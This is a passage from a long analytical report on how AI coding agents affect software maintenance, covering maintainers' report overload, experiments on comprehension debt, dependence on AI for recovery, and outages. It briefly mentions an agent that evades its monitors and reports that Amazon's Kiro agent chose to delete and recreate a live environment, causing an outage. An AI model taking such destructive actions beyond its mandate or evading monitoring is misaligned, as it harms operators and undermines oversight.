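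The analysis relies on public documents, so it covers how work should happen rather than how it actually happens. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the problems by likelihood or severity. They used a language model to suggest some of the candidate problems and acknowledge that other analysts might produce a different list. One of their three methods also assumes that everyone in the system is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. They give good reasons to ask laboratories for the data, but no evidence that oversight there has already failed.

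### The load on open-source maintainers

The evidence on open-source maintainers is more direct. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Those on projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the code changes they received were low quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. On these larger projects, burnout had become a greater worry than code quality. About a quarter of projects had no check on AI-assisted code. The estimates are rough, and the question groups good AI-written patches with bad human ones. Respondents also reported that AI cut their reviewing time by more than 40 percent, and three in four maintainers used AI tools to help vet contributions. If the reported reduction is real, it would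 offset much of the extra volume, though AI saves less time on complex changes.

Security reports have increased even faster. In May 2026, Torvalds called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because many people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. He asked them to understand what they were sending and to include a patch. Security messages to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

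Many of the newer reports describe real flaws. Hackaday reports that in mid-October an automated system at OpenAI identified 2,300 candidate bugs in the Linux kernel and turned 948 of them into working attacks. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, says it takes 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. At that rate, one person would need about 12 to 24 forty-hour weeks to get through 948 reports, before fixing anything. OpenAI says it is also submitting patches, starting with the most critical bugs, but someone still has to audit the patches.

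The history of curl shows that the problem of poor security reports can be solved. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless AI output. By April the worthless reports had stopped. Nearly all the remaining reports were made with AI, but most were good, and a higher share described real vulnerabilities than in 2024. Stenberg warned at the time that a large number of good reports would overload maintainers even more. According to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, curl took no security reports in July so that its maintainers could rest, and it reopened on 3 August. Better reports had not reduced the work, because maintainers had to fix real vulnerabilities instead of just rejecting false reports.

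Agents can take on some of that work. GitHub's research group ran a maintenance agent on 13 open-source projects, many of them dormant. Syme's *The Impact of Automated Repository Maintenance Assistance* reports that the agent helped close 578 issues and that the typical project merged pull requests ten times as fast as before. The speed of the human maintainers' decisions mattered most. These results are a clear gain for a dormant project, but a maintainer can decide quickly by approving fixes without auditing them, and the number of closed issues would look the same.

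In a trial in November 2026, Microsoft and GitHub instead added more human checking before reports reached the maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the companies reduced 9,791 possible problems flagged by an AI system to 99 private reports, each with a suggested fix, for six open-source projects. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99. That is a much higher share than in Project Glasswing, although these six projects already received support from a GitHub fund and had far fewer reports.

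商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the filtering. Microsoft's model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix, spending about two days on each project. Fourteen of the 55 fixes had reached users in official releases by mid-November. The ImageMagick maintainer found that the checked reports saved a lot of time. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that fixing the problems was still the hard part and depended on maintainers' limited time.

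Microsoft sells security models and announced a new one alongside the results, and neither account shows how well the maintainers understood the fixes they merged. But the trial did address two of the causes of opacity by giving maintainers fewer reports to read and having a person test each diagnosis first. The two companies provided the expert work this required, about two days for the 16 or 17 reports that an average project received.

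## Understanding a system and losing that understanding

A maintainer can understand one patch and still not know the program well enough to write the next one. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur called this wider knowledge a theory of the program and argued that programmers form it as they write the code. People who have the theory can explain how the program relates to the outside world and why each part is the way it is, and they can judge where a change belongs. For the quota checker, they would know what a blank policy means for a customer, why requests should go through when a check breaks, and whether a new kind of limit belongs in the checker or in the billing program.

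Naur's main example was a compiler that one team wrote and a second team wanted to extend to handle a larger language. The second team had the code, full documentation and the first team's advice. Even so, the first team saw at once that the extensions it proposed ignored what the design already offered and would have spoiled it. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without that advice, the original structure was still visible but no longer of much use. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that nobody can fully rebuild the theory from code and documents. His evidence was a couple of projects he knew, and programmers do take over abandoned software and keep it going. But this takes them time, and they usually recover only part of what the builders knew.

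Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control rooms of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people may lack such knowledge just when they need it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including failures that nobody foresaw. Operators stay skilled by running the plant, so they lose practice once a machine runs it, but they still have to take over when something goes badly wrong. This problem can stay hidden for years because the first operators of an automated plant had learned by running one by hand. Bainbridge suggested that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

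An agent that fixes 95 of 100 bugs leaves people with the five it couldn't fix, which are probably the hardest. People then have to fix those five without what they would have learned from fixing the other 95. Programmers have one advantage over plant operators, since they can often restore an older version and then study the fault for days.

### What comprehension debt is

Comprehension debt is the gap between what people understand of a system and what they need to understand to maintain it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt in almost the same way. The size of the gap depends on the work ahead. A team needs to know much less about a program it will retire next month than about one it will maintain for ten years. If one engineer doesn't understand part of the system but a colleague does, that isn't a debt for the team.

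Technical debt is a flaw in the code itself. If a program reads policy limits directly in 3,000 places, changing how limits work will be slow, even for an engineer who understands all 3,000. AI may reduce this debt by tidying the code while people's understanding of it gets worse.

Design rationale is lost when the reasons for a decision disappear. For example, engineers might choose to let requests through during a failure and never write down why. Their successors can see what the code does but can't tell whether they are free to change it. Storey (2026) calls this intent debt in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*.

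A decline in general skill would affect a programmer's work on any system. Someone who has let AI fix every crash for two years may have forgotten how to trace a null pointer. General skill is different from understanding a particular system, so even an excellent programmer does not understand Service Control on their first day at Google.

These problems often occur together. Storey taught a course in which student teams quickly built software products. By the eighth week, one team could hardly make progress, because simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey looked into it with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together, and they hadn't written the reasons down. Student projects had the same trouble before AI, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show that AI caused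 it.

### Experiments on code that AI wrote

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether people understand code better when they write it themselves. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each got three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They solved one alone and one with an AI chatbot, and for the third they only read the description. The experimenters then put four small faults into each participant's two solutions, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the faults. They hadn't known they would be asked to do this, so they had no reason to study the code unusually hard.

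| Average per participant | Wrote the code alone | Wrote it with the chatbot | Had never seen the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent programming | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | none |
| Share of faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Participants found 11 percent more faults in their own code than in the chatbot-assisted code, and they finished searching their own code 20 percent sooner. On a measure that combines speed and success, the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043). Participants said they had found 59 percent of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 percent in the chatbot-assisted code. The experiment was so partly a test of memory, and a programmer who comes back to the code after two years would remember much less.

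With the chatbot, participants spent about ten minutes less on programming but half a minute more on searching, and they missed roughly one more fault for every three participants. Many teams would accept that trade-off for a small task that somebody can easily check.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap with a coding agent. They had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a given line changed. The agent users finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower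 on the questions. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average agent user did worse than nearly four in five chatbot users.

The students then added features to their games, this time with only the chatbot. Agent users did slightly better overall because they started from better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for its quality. So good code can make up for poor understanding, at least in a program this small. Careful review seemed to help somewhat. Agent users who accepted changes file by file scored higher than those who let changes through automatically, but still below the chatbot group's average. However, there were only seven of these reviewers, and they already knew more about web programming.

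*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing maintenance, because its 15 graduate students had to extend a 3,818-line program they hadn't written. They added one feature without AI and then another with GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the task in about half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. Their understanding of the program hardly changed. They answered 52 percent of the comprehension questions correctly without Copilot and 48 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.59).

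Everyone in that experiment used Copilot second. Knowing the program better by then could have raised their scores, but tiredness could have cancelled this out. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot by pasting in its first answer, but scored only 5 of 15 on comprehension. The students who understood the program best looked back at the code an average of 10.8 times after writing it, compared with 2.3 times for the others. Looking back may improve understanding, or people who understand more may check more.

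Oertel and colleagues report that Alakmeh and colleagues tested 21 people and found no major difference in comprehension between those who worked with AI and those who worked without it. When Alakmeh and colleagues grouped participants by working style, those who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned elsewhere. Tavantzis and colleagues emphasise the finding about working style. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI than the overall comparison, because people who already understood less may have been more likely to let the AI direct the work.

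Shen and Tamkin studied skill rather than knowledge of one system. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a 52-person experiment in which professional engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz than those who did not, and were not significantly faster. In a larger trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 people, access to an AI assistant instead raised the scores that people later achieved without it. The gains went mainly to participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

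### From short tasks to infrastructure maintained for years

Judging by these experiments, people probably learn less about code when AI writes most of it and they have no particular reason to study it. The evidence is much weaker for a kernel or a machine-learning framework. Most participants in the comprehension experiments were students, they worked for a couple of hours at most, and they answered questions soon afterwards. The program that Qiao and colleagues used had less than one percent as many lines as the Zig code in Bun.

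The effect over several years could be smaller or larger. Programmers forget their own code, so the advantage of having written it should shrink. But someone who has forgotten the details of a system they built may relearn it more quickly than someone who never learned it. Gaps in understanding could also add up as agents build on code that nobody studied. Balepur and colleagues suggest testing people's comprehension at intervals over many projects, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

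Most maintainers of old software didn't write it, so the useful comparison for them is between a patch from an agent and a patch from a colleague. None of these experiments tested that. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants missed a fifth of the faults in code written with the chatbot and a third of those in unseen code. The result for unseen code may be more relevant to a maintainer who receives a finished patch from an agent, because that maintainer hasn't written the prompts or fitted the answers together, as the participants who used the chatbot had. A maintainer who knows the surrounding program well would probably miss fewer than a third.

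### Handing the next bug back to the AI

The evidence on longer periods comes from practitioners' accounts. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations who build coding agents or the models and tools behind them. Eighteen of them used coding agents in their daily work, so their accounts are partly about AI maintaining the software that AI runs on.

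One interviewee recalled that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had "started to give up" reading them. Another knew that the AI-written code contained "a landmine" but felt unable to stop. A third said that when a bug appears in such code, nobody understands the code, so the team gives the bug to an AI system to analyse and fix, then reruns the tests.

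Handing repairs to an AI agent can become self-reinforcing. Somebody used to have to learn how part of the program worked in order to fix a bug, and that person would know it the next time. If an agent makes the repair, nobody learns how that part works. The program now also contains a patch that nobody has studied, which makes it more tempting to hand over the next bug. Lyu and colleagues write that this practice bypasses comprehension debt rather than repaying it.

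They list the practice as "53.9% effective". The figure comes from a survey in which 80 people who build coding agents rated 12 practices on a five-point scale from "very ineffective" to "essential". It is presumably the share who gave one of the higher ratings. For example, 41 of 76 respondents would make 53.9 percent, if four had chosen "I don't know". The survey didn't measure how many bugs AI fixed. Even people who build coding agents rated this practice lowest of the 12, though roughly half still seem to have found it useful.

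It isn't clear how common the loop is or whether it gets worse over time. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and concluded that the loop still needs investigation. The sources describe code that engineers avoid touching and repairs that take hours because nobody knows the system. But the researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so they were unlikely to find teams without these problems. Oertel and colleagues cite a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and colleagues, in which routine, trusting use of AI was associated with less reflection and critical thinking. That fits the loop, but it could also mean that less reflective students rely on AI more.

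### What practitioners do about it

Some teams require a comprehension check before they merge AI-written code. The developer submitting it has to explain what the change does when everything works, how it can fail, and why the team chose this approach. One practitioner described setting up an agent that quizzes developers about the code and doesn't record the change until they can explain it.

An experiment outside programming suggests that such checks could work. Oertel and colleagues describe research by Grinschgl and colleagues, in which people who handed part of a task to a tool did worse on a surprise memory test. When participants knew about the test beforehand, the disadvantage almost vanished, even though they still had to use the tool. Programmers who know they will have to explain a patch may likewise pay more attention to it. At the company that doubled its pull requests, a ten-minute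 explanation of each one would take the average developer about seven and a half hours a month, not counting the listener's time. A company could spare that much time, but an unpaid maintainer with forty open reports might not be able to.

Other teams limit the size of changes. One developer never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Small changes are also easier to undo separately. Limiting size doesn't help with a fix like the four-line kernel patch, where the difficulty lies outside the changed lines, and it slows a team that has thousands of security holes to close. Some practitioners therefore set limits according to risk. They let AI write routine code and prototypes freely, but want a person to understand any code that handles log-ins or payments, deletes data, or changes a database's structure.

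Many practitioners also recommend decision records, short documents in which a team writes down what it decided, why, and which alternatives it rejected. For Service Control, the team might record that requests go through when a quota check breaks because blocking paying customers does more harm than a missed limit. A new engineer or an agent could use that sentence to choose the right patch. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two roundtables where people from industry described keeping specifications, prompts and agents' logs alongside the code. Participants also discussed a case that tests wouldn't catch, in which the software keeps working while the organisation loses the knowledge to change or audit it confidently.

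If Naur was right, no document can replace the programmers' own knowledge, so team members also need to talk to one another. Storey recommends sessions in which developers explain code they didn't write. The review by Tavantzis and colleagues includes another proposal, a quarterly audit of frequently changed files with AI-written code that tests whether two engineers can explain each file. This would measure understanding much more directly than counting approvals. These remedies are still mostly advice, and the review doesn't show which of them work.

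One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees proposed keeping the specifications, tests and AI tools instead of the code, and regenerating the program whenever the team needed a new version. In the survey, 67.1 percent of respondents rated this idea effective. Naur also thought that a new team might do better to rewrite an old program from scratch than to revive it, but he expected the team to gain its own theory of the program by writing it. If an agent does the rewriting, the new program may be cleaner, but people won't understand it any better unless they study it.

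### Systems that nobody ever understood whole

Even before AI, no single person understood all of a large system such as the Linux kernel. Storey acknowledges this and cites research from 1988 that had already found it. So the fact that nobody understands a whole system is not a sign of a new problem.

Maintenance depends on whether somebody understands each part of a program. Suppose a program has 100 parts and ten engineers, each of whom knows 20 parts picked at random. The chance that nobody knows a given part is 0.8¹⁰, so about 11 parts have no one who understands them. If each engineer knows only ten parts, the chance rises to 0.9¹⁰, and about 35 parts have no one. Halving what each engineer knows more than triples the number of parts that nobody knows. Real teams don't divide knowledge at random, and a manager who sees the gaps can assign people to fill them. But the manager first has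 to find out who can still explain each part, and passing tests don't show this.

Long before coding agents, software had parts that nobody understood because the people who wrote them had left. AI could even reduce the number of such parts if it helps newcomers learn the code. Incomplete understanding is therefore neither new nor always dangerous, but we can't conclude from this that the gaps will stay as small as they were.

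### The comparison with compilers

Programmers rarely read the machine instructions that a compiler produces. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees recalled that people at first distrusted compilers and wanted to check the output, but later mostly stopped writing machine code. The interviewee predicted that "AI will be the same thing". The comparison is worth taking seriously because programmers gained a great deal from no longer having to think about machine instructions.

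The comparison between AI agents and compilers fails first because people's instructions to agents are less complete than source code. Source code determines what the compiled program must do. If the source lets a request with a blank policy through and the compiled program refuses it, the compiler is wrong, and its developers can fix it. The instruction "stop the crash on blank policies" leaves the agent to decide whether to let such requests through or refuse them. If nobody has stated a preference, there is no standard for checking the agent's decision.

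Programmers also still read and understand the source code that a compiler translates. A coding agent writes the source code itself, from a prompt in ordinary language that many teams don't keep. The comparison with compilers would hold better for a team that kept an exact specification, changed only the specification, and generated the code from it each time. Some of the interviewees have started moving toward this by storing an agent's written instructions with the code and testing them like software.

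A compiler also normally gives the same output for the same source and settings, so its developers can reproduce a fault that a user finds. One interviewee ran the same agent with the same model twice and got different scores. The model's provider can also update the model, which may change how a team's agent behaves even though the team changed nothing. People could still trust a tool whose output varies as they trust a compiler if something reliably checked each result against an exact requirement. The port of Bun came fairly close to having such a check, but 19 regressions still got through. Most bug fixes have no reference version to check against because the old version contains the bug.

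### Explanations on demand

If nobody remembers how a piece of code works, a maintainer can ask an AI system to explain it. This is an advantage over older software, whose authors may have retired or died. *TARS* (2026) describes an agent that explains code inside the programmer's editor. In a study, 18 participants understood code faster and with less mental effort when they used the agent. Contractor and Reyes' results also suggest that people can learn from an assistant when they use it for explanations.

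People often don't use AI to explain code. In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, 10 of the 15 students said that Copilot hadn't helped them understand the program, and most had used it to produce code. The students had a time limit and nobody had told them to ask for explanations, so a team with a comprehension check might get much better results. AI explanations can also be wrong, as many were in the case of automated repairs, and a reader needs some knowledge of the program to notice. Storey warns that a team may collect AI-written documentation and believe it understands a system that nobody has thought about. Maintainers also need a working AI system to get an explanation, which may be a problem during an outage.

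When asked about code, a model can explain what the code does better than why, because the code itself shows what it does. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth. Unlike a programmer, the model "has no way to ask" the colleague who wrote the code.

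## Dependence on AI maintenance and recovery without it

A company depends on AI maintenance for a service if *R*, the time its people would need to restore the service without AI, is greater than *T*, the longest outage of that service the company can tolerate. Dependence in this sense isn't determined by the share of patches AI writes. A company may therefore have AI write nine patches in ten without depending on it, or become dependent by delegating only the hardest tenth.

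Restoring a service can be much quicker than repairing its code, as it was with Google's off-switch.

Suppose a payments company can tolerate eight hours without its quota checker, and six of its engineers know the checker well. Over the next two years, four of those engineers leave, and AI agents make nearly all the repairs.

| Step, without AI | Hours now | Hours in two years | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
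| Reach someone who knows the checker | 0.5 | 3 | Two such people remain, and one is on holiday |
| Find the cause | 2 | 9 | Nobody has studied the agents' patches |
| Write and review the patch | 1 | 3 | The engineers are out of practice |
| Test and deploy it | 1.5 | 2 | Agents usually run the release tools |
| Total (*R*) | 5 | 17 | |

The company doesn't depend on AI now, because it can restore the service without AI in five hours and can tolerate an outage of eight. In two years it will depend on AI, because recovery without it will take twelve hours longer. Seven of those extra hours will go to finding the cause, and that part is comprehension debt. The company's outage records would show no change, since an agent would restore the service within an hour in either year. A company can also become dependent without losing any skill. If customers came to rely on this one so heavily that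 it could tolerate only a four-hour outage, it would be dependent today, because recovery without AI takes five.

For security holes, *T* is the time until somebody exploits the hole, because a service with an open hole keeps running. The cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth puts the average at minus seven days, in a post reprinted in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*. She presumably means that attackers typically use a hole a week before its patch exists. If so, neither people nor AI could patch in time, though faster patching would still shorten the exposure. Large organisations can patch somewhat faster by adding staff. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had 3,000 employees patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed and hired 1,000 contractors to help them.

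Perlroth also writes that people now depend on software that "increasingly few people can repair". She may be right, but checking would require measuring *R*, and an organisation whose AI tools have always been available has had little occasion to measure it.

### When the repair tools need repairing

In a circular dependence, an AI system runs on software that only that AI system, or one like it, can repair. Claude Code partly fits this description because it runs on Bun, which Claude ported to Rust. The dependence would become circular only if Bun's developers could no longer repair Bun themselves.

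To see how a circular dependency might arise, suppose that in June an agent patches a popular runtime and introduces a date-handling bug that has no effect until 1 November. Users install the new version over the summer, and it works. On 1 November, every program that uses the runtime crashes on startup.

1. The coding agents that would normally write the fix run on the same runtime, so they crash too.
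2. Engineers reinstall the version from May. The agents still won't start, because they use a function that the runtime gained in August.
3. The engineers decide to write the patch by hand. Nobody on the team has studied this part of the code, and it takes them two days.
4. They try to build a corrected release, but the build pipeline also runs on the runtime.

The delay matters because if the patch had crashed programs at once, the first users to install it would have noticed, and everyone else would have kept the old version. There are also several ways out of the circular dependency. Someone may have a laptop with last spring's copy of everything, or a rival company's agent may run on a different runtime. All of these would have to fail together to block recovery, which seems unlikely today for any single runtime but would become more likely if the agents shared more of their software.

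A smaller circular dependency, with no AI involved, hampered Facebook's recovery from an outage in October 2021. The Carnegie Endowment's *Systemic Cyber Risk* (2022) describes how someone entered a wrong command during routine maintenance, and a bug in the auditing system let it run. The command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres. Network failures then kept repair staff from reaching the affected systems, even in person. The outage lasted six hours. Facebook's staff mainly needed access to the systems, whereas the engineers in the runtime example would also need to learn the code.

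Electricity companies plan for a similar problem. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and control systems before they can start, and after a total blackout the grid can't supply it. Grid operators therefore keep some plants that can start on their own, such as hydroelectric stations with a diesel generator. In a procedure called a black start, one of these plants sends power down a line to a larger station, which starts up and feeds the next. The operators reconnect customers in small blocks, because too much demand at once would bring the grid down again. Restarted software can also collapse under too much demand, as it did in one region during Google's outage.

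For software, the counterpart of a self-starting plant is a set of tools and people that can work when the agents can't.

| What people need | What they would use it for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An old working version of the runtime and of the programs on it | Getting some machines running | It can't read newer data |
| Build tools that don't use the runtime | Turning corrected source code into a release | They download parts from a server that is down |
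| Documentation they can read offline | Learning the structure and the order of restarting | It describes the program as it was two years ago |
| Practised staff | Finding the cause and writing the patch | The last repair they made by hand was years ago |

Software is in some ways easier to prepare for recovery than a power grid. An old copy costs almost nothing to store, and engineers can rehearse on spare machines without interrupting service. But an old runtime becomes less useful with every change to the programs around it, whereas a hydroelectric station does much the same job from year to year.

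### Why going back gets harder

A patch is easy to undo until other patches depend on it. Suppose a patch gives the quota checker a new function for reading limits, and each later patch has a 5 percent chance of using that function. After ten more patches, there is a 60 percent chance that none of them uses it and engineers can remove the first patch without changing the others. After 100, the chance is 0.6 percent. If a project merges ten patches a week, engineers can probably still remove the first patch this way after roughly a week. If agents raise the rate to 100 a week, they are very unlikely to be able to do so by the end of that week.

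On 12 November 2026, most users lost access to their Exchange Online mailboxes for almost 24 hours because an old patch had introduced a defect in the gateway servers that handle Microsoft 365's network traffic. According to a Microsoft executive's account in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the company released the patch gradually from July, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. On the day of the outage, extra traffic from Teams reached the servers during North America's busiest hours, while about 14 percent of capacity was offline. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) states that the servers could normally have handled this combination. With the defect, more than 80 percent of them stopped responding.

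Microsoft's engineers couldn't simply use the normal rollback procedure to end the global outage in November, because it reverses recent updates and the faulty one dated from July, as Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* explains. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and put it back. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) adds that they did reverse the July change on part of the capacity at 07:20 UTC on 13 November. By then the outage had lasted 15 hours, if it began at 16:20 UTC the day before, as International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports. Reversing the update was therefore possible but slow. Microsoft said AI played no part in the outage, so the case is about old patches in general.

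Going back to an older version of the software also reopens the security holes that later patches had closed. By then those holes are public, and attackers can study the patches to find them. In 2021, the volunteers who maintain Log4j took two weeks to patch a severe hole, and attacks began before they released the patch. They needed a second and a third patch to close further gaps. Anyone who had trouble with the third patch and went back to the second would have reopened a publicly documented gap.

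Engineers can get around this by copying only the security fixes into the old version. But they may have to adapt each fix to code the fix's author never saw, which requires people who understand both versions.

### One mistake in many places

A common-mode failure has one cause and makes many supposedly separate components fail together. Suppose 20 libraries each have their own maintainer, and each maintainer has a 5 percent chance of making a particular mistake. On average, one library will have the mistake. If the maintainers err independently, the chance that ten or more libraries have it is about one in 90 million. Now suppose one model maintains all 20 and makes the mistake either everywhere or nowhere, again with a 5 percent chance. The average is still one library, so average patch quality would look the same, but there is now a 5 percent chance that all 20 have the mistake.

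When AI maintains many real projects, its mistakes across them are partly correlated. A model sees different code in each project, so it would rarely make the same mistake in all of them. But Team Atlanta's results on Wireshark and Log4j suggest that using several models doesn't make their mistakes independent. The model updates that agent builders described to Lyu and colleagues can also affect every customer's agents at about the same time.

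On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Although this was not an AI case, it showed how much damage one fast, uniform change can do. The crashed machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows devices, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the affected Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion, of which insurance covered only 10 to 20 percent, according to wallstreet-online's *Banken, Flughäfen, Geheimdienste*.

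Blaze Media's *Tech meltdown* reports that CrowdStrike sent out a fix after 79 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't stay on long enough to receive it. Staff had to start those machines in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. People knew the fix within hours but needed days to apply it everywhere. An AI agent that patches thousands of servers through one update system could also leave them crashed and unable to receive a fix remotely.

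Organisations that fail at the same time also compete for the same helpers, which raises *R* for each of them. Perlroth wrote that she was hearing of six-month backlogs at the firms companies call after a break-in.

Sharing a model also has a benefit, but only while the agents are running. Once somebody recognises the mistake, agents could search all 20 libraries for it in an afternoon. The Log4j hole had to be fixed without that kind of help, and experts expected it to take years to fix everywhere because the library is embedded in so many programs.

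### Outages after AI-made changes

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had the best-known outage linked to an AI agent's change. In December 2025, its engineers let the coding agent Kiro alter a live system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage that followed lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which relies on anonymous sources who spoke to the Financial Times. Amazon called the AI's involvement a coincidence. According to TechTarget, the company said the outage affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and blamed a user who had misconfigured the access settings.

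The two accounts disagree more about blame than about oversight. If the settings let an agent delete a live environment, nobody had properly constrained the agent. For this section, it would be more useful to know how the engineers rebuilt the service and whether they used AI to do it, but there has been little public discussion of either.

Amazon later stopped junior and mid-level engineers from releasing AI-assisted code without a senior engineer's approval. *A high blast radius*, an article by the software vendor Tessl, links the rule to a string of incidents, some involving AI-assisted changes. The rule keeps senior engineers in contact with the code, but it also gives more review work to the people the company would most need in an emergency.

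According to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, the US National Security Agency had an outage in November 2026 after patching flaws in PHP. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that some systems didn't come back up after staff patched them, and that the agency's internal network was disrupted for three days. Restoring the systems unpatched might have been faster, but would have left them with flaws that had been public for weeks. Two of Matishak's sources told him that intelligence work on the Middle East carried on, so the agency evidently had ways to work without the full network, and *T* for that work was longer than three days.

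AI is known to have found the flaw in this case, but public accounts don't establish who wrote the patch. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) called this the only recent outage with an explicit, public link to AI. However, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches for AI-found flaws had also caused that week's outages at several banks. JPMorgan Chase instead blamed a software bug in its own hardware.

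Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many updates and attackers exploit known holes. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies work through the old flaws. If he is right, some of this pressure is temporary, but a company that hands its patching to AI agents during the peak may not have the staff to take it back later.

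A survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, suggests that smaller incidents are common. Of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies, 81 percent reported an outage or other live-software incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The share could be this high even if AI-assisted changes rarely cause incidents. If a company releases 2,000 such changes in six months and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an incident, the company has an 86 percent chance of at least one. The survey also gives no comparable figure for human-written code.

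Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports two other results from the survey that bear more directly on recovery. Ninety-three percent of the leaders had seen an AI hallucination lead to a wrong diagnosis of a fault, and they said 35 percent of AI-written code goes live before their teams fully understand it. These are managers' estimates, and Undo profits from worry about debugging. Still, teams with these problems may need people who know the code even while their AI tools are working.

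### When AI companies withdrew their models

A government decision can also stop AI maintenance. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order after 18 days. General access to Fable 5 returned a day later, which is why McCann (2026) counts 19 days in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

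Anthropic's account mentions no delayed repairs, although the company wouldn't necessarily know about a customer's delayed patch. The suspension was also a weak test of dependence. Hardly anyone could have come to depend on a model in three days, and every other Claude model kept working, as Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* told developers at the time. Customers could switch to the model they had used the week before. Suddenly losing every Claude model after two years of heavy use would test dependence much better.

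The restored Fable 5 came with a stricter safety filter. Anthropic admits that the filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Finding and fixing a security hole can look a lot like preparing to exploit it, so a maintainer could lose the stronger model for the security work that made it worth using. The loss would be hard to notice because the agent would still answer.

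In September 2026, OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models. Coding agents can't work without tools, so a pause covering the model a team relied on would stop repairs completely. There seem to be no published reports of maintenance stalling because of this pause or Fable 5's suspension. The lack of reports could mean that dependence was low, or that customers switched models without reporting it.

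### Keeping recovery possible

**Staged release** means giving a change to a few machines first and to the rest over days or weeks. If CrowdStrike had done this in 2024, a faulty update might have stopped thousands of computers instead of millions. Microsoft staged the July fix, but the defect still got through because the conditions that triggered it didn't occur during the rollout. Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker servers with fewer processor cores, on which the defect was less likely to appear. Staged release also delays security patches for the last machines to receive them, so a team has to weigh the risk of a bad patch against the risk of leaving a vulnerability unpatched for longer.

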